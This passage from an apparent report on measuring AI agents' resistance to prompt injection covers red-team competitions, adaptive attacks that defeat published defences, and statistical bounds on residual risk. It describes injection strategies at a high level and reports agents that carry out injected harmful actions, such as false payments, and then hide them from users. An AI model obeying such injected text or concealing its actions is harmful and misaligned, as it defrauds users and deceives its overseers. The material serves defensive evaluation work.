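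KNighter produced 37 usable checkers from 61 repairs. These checkers found 92 new bugs, which had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average. About 35% of the checkers' reports were false alarms. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the rules narrow. A rule about one memory function is easier to get right than a rule about every function that can fail, but it finds fewer kinds of mistake.

*QLCoder* (2025) starts from public vulnerability reports instead and turns them into queries for CodeQL, a widely used static analyser. Developers can rerun a query to check a repair, or to find the same mistake and variants of it in code that nobody has attacked. Rerunning a saved attack as a regression test covers only one known route.

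The firm's analyst could turn the attack that put a false account number in memory into a rule that no agent may store bank details taken from mail without a clerk's confirmation. The analyst would first check that the rule flags the old harness and passes the repaired one, as KNighter does. Applying the rule to the firm's other agents might then reveal that the payroll agent accepts new bank details from employees' emails in the same way.

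Some findings have no such counterpart in the code. If the intake model follows one phrasing of a hidden instruction but not another, no line of the harness explains why. A firm can still watch for the consequences. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) converts findings from simulated attacks into rules for monitoring logs. In one attack, the tester asks an application to list all its tools. The resulting rule searches the model's replies for the tools' names, so it also catches someone who gets the list by asking indirectly what the assistant can do.

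### Faults outside the map

A team that follows a map will spend little time on what the map omits, and maps of agents omit a good deal. Wang and colleagues examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not flagged, and found that nine had a risk it should have reported. LLMSmith also missed vulnerabilities, nine of them because of indirect function calls, which are common in Python. X-AgentRed begins its walks only at tools that a model has linked to a harm, so if the model doesn't recognise a tool's danger, no walk for that danger begins there.

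Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. Wu and colleagues checked 740 of ChainFuzzer's edges by hand and found 96.49% correct, but that figure doesn't measure how many edges the map is missing. ChainFuzzer also uses a language model to discard chains that an agent would be unlikely to follow in a realistic task. This saves effort, but an attacker has no reason to keep to realistic tasks.

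Attackers without a map also miss parts of the system, however, because a language model left to choose tools tends to reuse familiar combinations. The ten most frequently used tools accounted for 43.2% of tool use in STAC's attacks and 48.9% in TRACE's, compared with 24.3% in X-AgentRed's. The graph broadened the search, but more than half of the tools for each target still went unused, and the experiment provides no evidence about their safety.

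The usual answer is to reserve part of the effort for attacks that the map does not guide. X-AgentRed devotes at least half of each round to new random walks so that it doesn't just repeat variations of its past successes. But those walks follow the edges of the same graph, so they cannot use a connection that the graph lacks. To find attacks that use missing connections, the firm needs testers who have never seen the map.

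If the firm has 80 hours for attacks, it might give 60 to a team with the graph and 20 to people who receive only the assistant's address and a list of harms to cause. After each successful attack by the second group, the analyst checks whether the graph contains the path they used. If three of their ten successful attacks used connections missing from the graph, the firm should spend more hours on unguided attacks and on correcting the graph. If the graph contained all ten paths, the firm has some reason to trust it, though ten attacks are too few to rule out important gaps. None of these projects tested how best to divide the hours, so 60 and 20 are only a starting point.

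## Does a success rate measure the system or the attacker?

Suppose the invented firm hires two red teams and gives each a copy of the same assistant. The first team sends 200 invoices containing hidden lines collected from the internet, and two of the invoices lead to false payments. The second team studies how the assistant responds, rewrites its invoices accordingly and gets 60 false payments from 200 attempts. The firm has success rates of 1% and 30% for the same pipeline, and the difference comes from the attackers.

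The first team used a static attack, which it prepared in advance and never changed. The second team's attack was adaptive, since the team revised it based on the assistant's earlier responses. An attacker can also adapt to what they know about the defence. Published scores also vary with the attacker, as the very different results of X-AgentRed, STAC and TRACE against the same four models showed.

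### New attacks on the same model

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was then among the best at resisting the attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark later used to test FIDES. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red-teamers from the institute and its British counterpart, AISI, then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the benchmark's office tasks and holding back others for testing. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

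The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack settings, although the red-teamers had developed them only on office tasks. A real attacker might therefore succeed without knowing much about the firm's assistant. Results from the older attacks would also have misled a buyer, because the model resisted those attacks clearly better than its previous version did.

CAISI then tried each attack 25 times on five harmful tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% with the same model and attacks. The average also hid large differences between the tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting files for ransom. A firm needs a separate rate for each harm, because a 3% chance of sending a payment to the wrong person matters much more than a 30% chance of sending them a greeting.

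### One competition, several success rates

Public competitions bring in far more attackers than one institute can employ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, with AISI among the sponsors. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded.

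About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The organisers report an average of 12.7% because they divided the successes by user sessions instead of attempts. Every model eventually broke its rules in every scenario, so the rate by scenario was 100%. All three figures are correct, and a vendor could report whichever suited its purpose.

OpenAI's o3 joined late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, presumably because participants had already learned what worked on other models.

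Gray Swan's follow-up in late 2025 covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%.

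In most of these scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. Opus 4.5 acted much less often and concealed the action about a quarter of the time when it did. Counting actions alone would have roughly doubled the attack success rate for Gemini and roughly quadrupled it for Opus. The invented firm would want these higher figures, because it loses the money whether or not the assistant mentions the payment.

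Even the order of the models depended on the attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin. But when Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model, the attacks succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova Premier (51%) than against Gemini (45%). Opus 4.5 remained the most robust, at 2.5%.

In the reruns, attacks that broke strong models also worked on weak ones much more often than the reverse. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A firm that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore get a reassuring score whatever the model's weaknesses.

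Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A stranger writing to the firm would know less. But the bound applies only to attackers no more skilled or persistent than the participants, and a few skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes.

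### Defences that had looked strong

In October 2025, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get past a model's own safeguards). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the group adapted its attacks to each defence, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*).

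Two of the defences use prompts that help the model keep to the user's task. The success rate against them was as low as 1% with AgentDojo's static attacks, but an adaptive search raised it above 95%. Against a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Among the detection programs with a reported figure, the most resistant had an attack success rate of 71%.

Nasr and colleagues placed no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether someone could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. Their figures therefore don't predict how often a casual attacker with a few hours would succeed. They also tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. They accept that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attackers. If the firm mostly receives mass-produced fraud, a static test is a reasonable guide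 to how much of it will get through, but not to what a determined thief could do.

Keeping the design of the MELON defence secret helped a little, but the defence was weak either way. MELON runs the model a second time to look for signs of an injection. When a search was given no information about MELON, 76% of its attacks succeeded. With full details of the design, the rate rose to 95%.

On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and human participants succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans because more than 500 people took part in the competition and a scenario counted if any of them succeeded. The result is still a good reason not to rely on automated attacks alone.

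### Better attackers in 2026

The competition has continued, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. By that autumn, attacks from the competition rarely worked on the best models, succeeding less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The models may have become very hard to redirect, or these attacks may only have become too weak to reveal the remaining vulnerabilities.

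*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. The Google DeepMind researchers built an attacker from teams of AI agents that search for injections and share what they learn. They tested it on 100 artificial scenarios in which the attacker tries to make the target agent call an unrelated tool. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record health data. These calls are usually harmless, so a model cannot do well just by recognising dangerous requests.

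Every model the researchers tested became much less resistant when they gave the attacker more capable models. The targets included four versions of Gemini and several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Gemini models ran without Google's protections outside the model, so the results do not describe Google's finished products. The researchers also count a scenario as a success for the attacker if the search finds one working injection, which gives higher success rates than counting every attempt.

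A weak attacker can make the same models look safe. Kurakin and colleagues tried Siren, the only freely reproducible adaptive attacker they could find. It rarely succeeded, even against an earlier generation of models. A firm that tested its assistant only with Siren would probably get a low success rate and learn very little from it.

### More attacks but a weaker defence

Developers also use successful attacks as training material. An automated red team attacks a model, and the developer saves the injections that work and trains the model to ignore them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the red team that succeeds more often is the better choice for this. It used two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which are language models trained to write injections.

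Both tools attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three kinds of attack that were not used in training. Two of the three repeatedly revised their injections, making about 250 attempts per task. The most successful attack against the copy trained on PISmith's collection succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the most successful attack against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

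The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second training method. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and gets a reward for completing them without obeying the injection. In supervised training, it imitates recorded examples of correct behaviour. The table converts the published percentages into tasks lost out of 40.

| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
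|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 8 | 6 |

The larger collection gave the worse result in three of four cases, but three of the four differences are only one or two tasks. On Llama, the two tools had also collected almost the same number of attacks (1,783 and 1,671), so the Llama results have little bearing on whether more attacks help. The main evidence that more attacks can make a defence worse is the difference between 19 and 11, and even that could be chance with only 40 tasks. The tasks were also unusually hard. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment better supports the weaker claim that a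 red team can find many more successful attacks without producing a better defence.

He and colleagues think the cause is repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as pretending the user's task is already finished, it earns a reward each time it reuses it. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but those features respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy such a check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist that trick but remain vulnerable to others.

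To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack, then grouped the descriptions into a list of basic strategies. Another model rated from 0 to 1 how well the list explained attacks from an outside source. If a tool kept finding new strategies, the rating should have risen as its collection grew. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the early rounds.

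PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, adds a reward for new strategies:

coverage reward = s × (1 − E)

Here s is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and E is the rating of how well the strategies already on the list explain the attack. Among successful attacks, a reworded version of a known trick might have an E of 0.9 and get a reward of 0.1, while a new kind of attack with an E of 0.1 would get 0.9. With this reward, the rating on the outside attacks rose to about 0.60.

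The attackers that kept revising their injections succeeded on at most 4 of the 40 hard tasks against agents trained with PIPETTE. The hardened Qwen3-4B also completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% before training, so it had not become safer by refusing to work. These results fit the explanation but do not test it separately, because PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns from the attacks. The models are small, and the measure of variety depends on how language models group attacks by strategy.

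### Counting strategies instead of successes

A similar example comes from human attackers in the late-2025 competition, where Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful entries from one participant. Together, the entries worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A count of successes would include all 63, but a developer would probably want to treat them as one weakness.

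If 11 of the 12 successful attempts in the invented firm's first exercise used rewordings of the same hidden line and one used a file on the shared drive, the team found two strategies. A repair that stopped the first strategy would cut the success rate from 6% to 0.5%, but the second would still work. The firm should therefore record both the number of successes and the number of distinct strategies, and list the successes under each strategy.

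Researchers have no agreed way to decide when two attack strategies are distinct. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) surveyed more than twenty public collections of prompt injections and found that none used a standard set of categories. It proposes six broad classes, based on how an injection's text gets a model to follow it. Attacks often combine techniques from several classes, so a count of distinct strategies will never be exact, but even rough classes can reveal gaps in test coverage. Widely used benchmarks for agents tested only some of the possible methods, and participants in an email-attack competition favoured methods that those benchmarks neglect.

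Developers can also count the routes through which a hidden instruction can reach an agent. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for these routes, each a combination of source and tool. When it finds one, it temporarily blocks that route so that it has to look for others. At the firm, this would prevent a team from spending a whole week on email attachments while the shared drive and the memory went untested.

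### Published figures for leading models

AI companies now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. The table gives figures from 2026, along with any test conditions published with them.

| Model | Attack and setting | Attempts and safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Restricted coding environment | 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
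| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use, extended reasoning on | 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Adaptive attacks on coding agents | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Direct attacks by OpenAI's automated red-teamer, GPT-Red | Counted per attempt | About 0.05% |
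| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect-injection tests | Counted per attempt | 3.77% |
| Recent Gemini models (autumn) | Attacks saved from the public competition | Not adapted to the model | Below 1% |

The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's system card, range from 0% to 78.6%. The invented firm could not adopt any of them as its own, because its assistant reads documents and uses tools, and neither setting closely resembles that.

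The 0.41% figure for Fable 5 comes from the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), which summarised the model's system card and gives 2.09% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Comparing two models from one company is more useful than comparing models from different companies, because the same tester probably used similar methods on both. But the meaning of 0.41% depends on whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. With 200 attempts per scenario, attacks that rarely succeed on a single attempt can still eventually succeed in many scenarios.

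TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the two GPT-5.6 results. The very low rate needs careful interpretation because the attacker was GPT-Red, which OpenAI had already used to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. The indirect rate is about 75 times higher, but the two tests differ in more than the model's familiarity with the attacker. Indirect injection is also the type that matters for a firm whose suppliers send it documents.

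None of these figures shows which company's models are safest. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and the older rates may not hold for them. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The same caution applies to a low rate of successful injections.

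### What to record about a test

A success rate is useful to people outside the red team only if the team also describes the attacker and the test. The example below shows how the firm's second team might do this for its 60 successes in 200 attempts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Had the standing instructions and knew about the 5,000-euro limit; no access to the code or the models' weights |
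| Budget | Two experienced testers for five days, plus 300 euros of model use |
| Attempts per task | Ten on each of 20 invoices; at least one success on 14 of them |
| Adaptivity | Knew how the mail filter worked and revised each invoice after seeing the assistant's reply |
| Judge | A program checked the bank ledger for transfers to unregistered accounts; a person read 30 of the 140 failed runs |
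| Coverage | Four strategies, through mail and the shared drive; nothing through the memory or the PDF vendor |

The entry on adaptivity has two parts because researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. PIPETTE distinguishes an attacker who knows how the defence works from one who revises an attack after watching the target respond. An attacker may do either without the other, so a team that reports only an "adaptive attack" has not told the reader which it used.

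The judge can change a result as much as the attacker can. X-AgentRed's average rate would have more than doubled if one judge's verdict had been enough to count an attack as a success. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges can also be manipulated, so an attack may fool the judge without achieving its goal. They checked their own successful attacks by hand. The firm's ledger check avoids most of this problem because it does not depend on a model's judgment.

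The team should also record the exact version and settings of everything it attacked, including which safeguards were on. When Dziemian and colleagues reran saved attacks on Kimi K2, the attacks worked 30% of the time with its reasoning step on and 35% with it off. In the competition, most models had that step off but three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had it on, which is another reason to be careful with the ranking.

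### Making scores comparable

A fair comparison of two pipelines requires the same attackers to test both with the same knowledge, budget, number of attempts and judge. The attackers also have to adapt to each pipeline separately. If they develop their attacks on one and only replay them on the other, the second will usually look safer.

The firm faces the same problem when it compares its assistant before and after a repair, so it should give the same team another five days to mount a fresh attack on the repaired assistant. If the success rate falls from 30% to 5%, the repair has probably helped.

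A series of results is also more informative than a single percentage. The team could report how many of the 20 invoices had led to a false payment after one, five and ten attempts, first with static attacks and then with adaptive ones. Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest adding a second series with increasingly capable attacking models. A pipeline that resists a weak attacker but fails against a slightly better one is a poor choice for a firm that expects to use it for several years.

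The team can check how strong its attacks are by running them on a reference pipeline with known weaknesses. Suppose they succeed in 2% of attempts on the firm's assistant and 3% on an unprotected copy. The low success rate on the assistant then mostly reflects weak attacks. If the rates are 2% and 70%, the firm has much better evidence that its protections work.

Scores from different organisations are harder to compare. If everyone uses the same public attacks, developers can train against them, and the scores will improve faster than the models' resistance to new attacks. But Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers keep their adaptive attackers private for fear of misuse, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

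An independent body could hold the attacks and run them for everyone. Dziemian and colleagues have taken a step towards this. They published their testing software but only a small sample of the attacks, offered to run the full set on request, and gave the complete data to AISI and CAISI. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its security measurements, according to its account of the competition, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

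Such a body would have to keep renewing its attacks, so scores from different years would not be comparable. It could reduce this problem by including one unchanged model in every round. If attackers break the unchanged model in 2% of attempts one year and 6% the next, they have probably improved, and a new model that scores 2% in the second year has withstood stronger attacks than the unchanged model did in the first.

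## What does a finished exercise show about the remaining risk?

Suppose the invented firm fixes the faults its red teams found and rehires the second team. The team sends 300 new doctored invoices to the repaired copy, and none leads to a false payment. The finance director must now decide whether to let the assistant keep handling real money.

Part of what she needs to know is settled. The false payments in the earlier ledger prove that the old version had a fault and that a stranger could reach it by email. A single success is enough, even if the same invoice fails the next hundred times. Whether the repair stops the old attack may be settled too, depending on how the developers fixed the fault. If the harness now refuses every account number that a clerk has not confirmed, the old attack cannot work as long as that code is correct and nobody changes it. If they only added a sentence to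 the prompt, the attack may still work occasionally, and the team can only estimate how often.

The success rate of new invoices like the team's is also an estimate. The 300 results can't show whether kinds of attack the team never tried would work, whether the vendor's real PDF reader, which the copy lacked, has faults, or how the assistant will behave after its next update.

### An upper limit from a clean result

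A clean result doesn't mean that the success rate is zero, but it makes high rates implausible. Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and no attempt affects another. The probability that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit, statisticians work out how large p can be before a clean result becomes too unlikely, which by convention means a probability below 5%:

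(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

The firm's 300 clean trials are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to 1%. Lowering this limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials, as the table shows for two-minute trials.

| Clean independent trials | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Time on one copy |
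|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 40 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 6 weeks |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million | 11 years |

For 20 trials, 3/n gives 15%, slightly more than the exact figure. The firm could run a hundred copies at once and finish the last row's runs in six weeks. But if each run cost ten cents, it would spend 300,000 euros, far more than it fears losing to theft.

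The 1% figure is an upper limit on the success rate, and the true rate may be far lower. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1%, only about one exercise in twenty would have no successes. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. A vendor whose product had a 1% rate could run twenty exercises, expect one with no successes and publish only that one, so the firm should ask how many exercises were run. A single success among the 300 attempts would have raised the limit to about 1.6%.

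Pandey and colleagues used the same calculation to get their 2.1% limit on missed threats. The formula assumes random sampling, and they had drawn their skills at random, but red teams seldom do this. The 200 attempts in the firm's first exercise were ten versions each of 20 invoices. If all the versions of an invoice tend to succeed or fail together, the team has made closer to 20 independent trials than 200. If no attempt had succeeded, the limit would then have been near 14% instead of 1.5%. A team that sends one invoice 300 times learns only how often that invoice works.

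### Many attempts at a low success rate

An attack with a success rate limited to 1% per attempt can still be likely to succeed if a stranger repeats it, and sending 100 emails costs almost nothing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the probability of at least one failure in n inputs as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

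| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The firm can use the two formulas together to work out how much testing a given aim requires. Suppose it expects 1,000 doctored invoices a year and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them works. The success rate must then be below about 0.005%, and showing this takes about 58,000 clean trials. The ratio is the same for any small success rate, so the firm needs about 58 clean trials for every attack it expects.

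The same arithmetic applies to mistakes that no attacker caused. At 120 invoices a day, an assistant that misreads one genuine invoice in a thousand will misread several a month. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, an agent's ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, its success across repeated trials. They consider reliability more important in many uses.

Attackers, however, do not make independent attempts, so their chances can differ widely even against a pipeline with the same average success rate. Suppose the 1% average arises because one wording in a hundred always fools the assistant and the rest never do. Someone who picks a wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, since the repeats add nothing. Someone who picks a new wording at random for each of the 100 attempts has a 63% chance. A thief who has already found the right wording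 on another firm's assistant succeeds with the first email.

Adaptive attackers also improve their chances as they go, and after the first success they can repeat the attack that worked until somebody notices. The firm's defenders can also make the attempts dependent on each other, by blocking a sender after the third suspicious invoice. Butler and Finelli assume a constant p and note that the analysis becomes harder and needs more testing when p varies over time. Because the firm's two red teams got 1% and 30% on the same assistant, any limit holds only for attacks produced the way the testers produced theirs.

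### Estimating the strategies nobody has seen yet

The 3/n limit uses only the number of attempts. The team's records also include which strategies turned up often and which only once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimator that uses such information to give the probability of an event that has never occurred. They worked it out while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts.

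Suppose a team makes 500 attempts on an unrepaired copy and sorts the successful ones by strategy. Twelve strategies have succeeded exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next attempt succeeds with a new strategy is

f₁ / n = 12 / 500 = 2.4%,

where f₁ is the number of strategies seen once. To see why, take any one of the 500 attempts and imagine that it came last. In 12 cases out of 500, it would have revealed a strategy that the other 499 had not. The next attempt should be about as likely to do so. At this rate the team can expect a new strategy after roughly 42 more attempts, so it would be too early to stop.

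*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this estimator into software testing through an analogy with ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest will miss many rare species and has to estimate from the catch how many are missing. In Böhme's framework, a test input is an insect, and the program's behaviour on that input is the insect's species. He argues that nearly all the information about the missing species comes from the rare species in the catch.

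The framework also has a formula for the total number of species. If the firm's team has seen 30 strategies in all, 12 of them once and 8 twice, the estimated total is at least

30 + 12² / (2 × 8) = 39,

so at least nine successful strategies are probably still undiscovered. A further formula predicts that another 500 attempts would reduce the chance of a new strategy per attempt from 2.4% to about 0.6%. The firm can compare that gain with the cost of another week of testing. Ecologists advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample, and this example stays just within that rule.

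Böhme also applies the estimator to campaigns that find no faults. The tester then counts ordinary behaviours, such as the path an input takes through the program. An input that exposed the first fault would also show a new behaviour, so the probability of a new behaviour is an upper bound on the probability of a fault. If 15 sequences of tool calls each appeared only once in the firm's 300 clean runs, the next invoice would have about a 5% chance of producing a new sequence. This is a looser limit on false payments than the 1% from the 3/n rule, but it is useful as a sign that the assistant still does things the team has not seen.

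### How good the estimates are

Böhme tested the framework by running AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably little bias and became more accurate as the campaigns went on. In a separate demonstration on an image-processing library, he predicted how much code AFL would have covered at later times. Most predictions were within one percentage point, but the failures are more relevant to red teams. Ten minutes in, the formula predicted 71.7% coverage at fifteen minutes, but AFL reached 83.3%. AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and builds further inputs from them, which led to a jump in coverage that the formula could not predict.

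Human attackers adapt as they learn from each reply, and some fuzzers adapt in a similar way. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studied such fuzzers and found that the standard estimators substantially understated the true risk. An engineer who trusted those estimators might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. The paper offers corrections for fuzzers, but nobody has shown that they work for people or language models that rewrite invoices.

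The estimator can also overestimate the risk. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that one input often triggers many new behaviours at once. In their example, the first run of a program visits 23 pieces of code, and the usual formula gives a probability of 23, though a probability cannot exceed 1. They count the runs that contain at least one behaviour seen only once, instead of counting the behaviours. On eight programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth. The firm should do the same, so that one strange invoice that sets off five unfamiliar tool calls counts once.

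Even a perfect estimate covers only what the tester's method can produce. Böhme compares this to a net that cannot catch insects smaller than its mesh. If the firm's team never writes to the assistant's memory, the undiscovered strategies that the 2.4% refers to do not include attacks through memory. Böhme (2018) adds in *Assurance in Software Testing* that the guarantees extend only to failures the checking program can recognise. For example, the firm's ledger check would miss a false payment to a registered merchant, however many times it occurred.

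He also recommends starting every test from exactly the same state, because the statistics are valid only if earlier tests do not influence later ones. For the firm, this would mean resetting the memory after each invoice, so the tests would miss the attack that takes a month. The team could instead treat a whole simulated month as one trial and reset the copy between months, but it would then need 300 simulated months to reach the 1% limit.

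### Forecasting from near misses

Most failed attempts come nowhere near succeeding, but some nearly work, and a simple count treats them alike. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces the harmful output. A prompt that a model refuses nearly every time may still have a probability of one in a thousand. As a developer tries more prompts, the highest probability among them rises, and the researchers found that it often rises predictably.

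Suppose, as an invented example with rounded numbers, that the most dangerous of 100 invoices works 0.1% of the time and the most dangerous of 1,000 works 1% of the time. The negative logarithm of the probability, −ln p, has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of invoices, the forecast continues as follows.

| Number of invoices | −ln p for the most dangerous one | Its probability of working |
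|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line through these ten points and extend it to get the forecast. The justification comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of very different quantities follow one of only three patterns, and the researchers assume the one called Gumbel.

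The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. To reduce computation, they usually calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model instead of repeated sampling.

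The forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings, the average error for the most dangerous prompt was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Many of those errors were in tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores.

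In a smaller test closer to real use, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would produce the keyword more than half the time. The forecasts also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist a shutdown, though a model may answer such questions differently from how it acts as an agent. All the models are old by late-2026 standards.

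Jones and colleagues also show that a large risk can come from many small ones. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of working, there is no single dangerous prompt to find and remove, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will work.

The firm could try this method on its assistant, but it cannot read the probability of a bank transfer from the model in a single pass, because the transfer depends on several steps and tools. It would instead have to run each of, say, 100 invoices 100 times, which takes two weeks on one copy of the assistant. If an invoice never triggers a transfer in 100 runs, its true success rate may still be as high as 3%. If none of the invoices ever triggers one, the method has no high scores to fit a line to. It is therefore more useful for a pipeline that occasionally fails than for one that seems secure.

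Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude and left out attackers who adapt. They assumed that future prompts would resemble those they had tested. A red team that searches deliberately for the worst invoice does not need this assumption, but the researchers note that such a search can find an attack too contrived for anyone to use, or miss a common one by looking in the wrong place. A forecast and a search make different assumptions, so each can reveal a risk that the other leaves out.

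### The limit that reliability engineers reached in 1993

Aircraft software engineers had to do the same arithmetic decades ago, for much stricter targets. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that this is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

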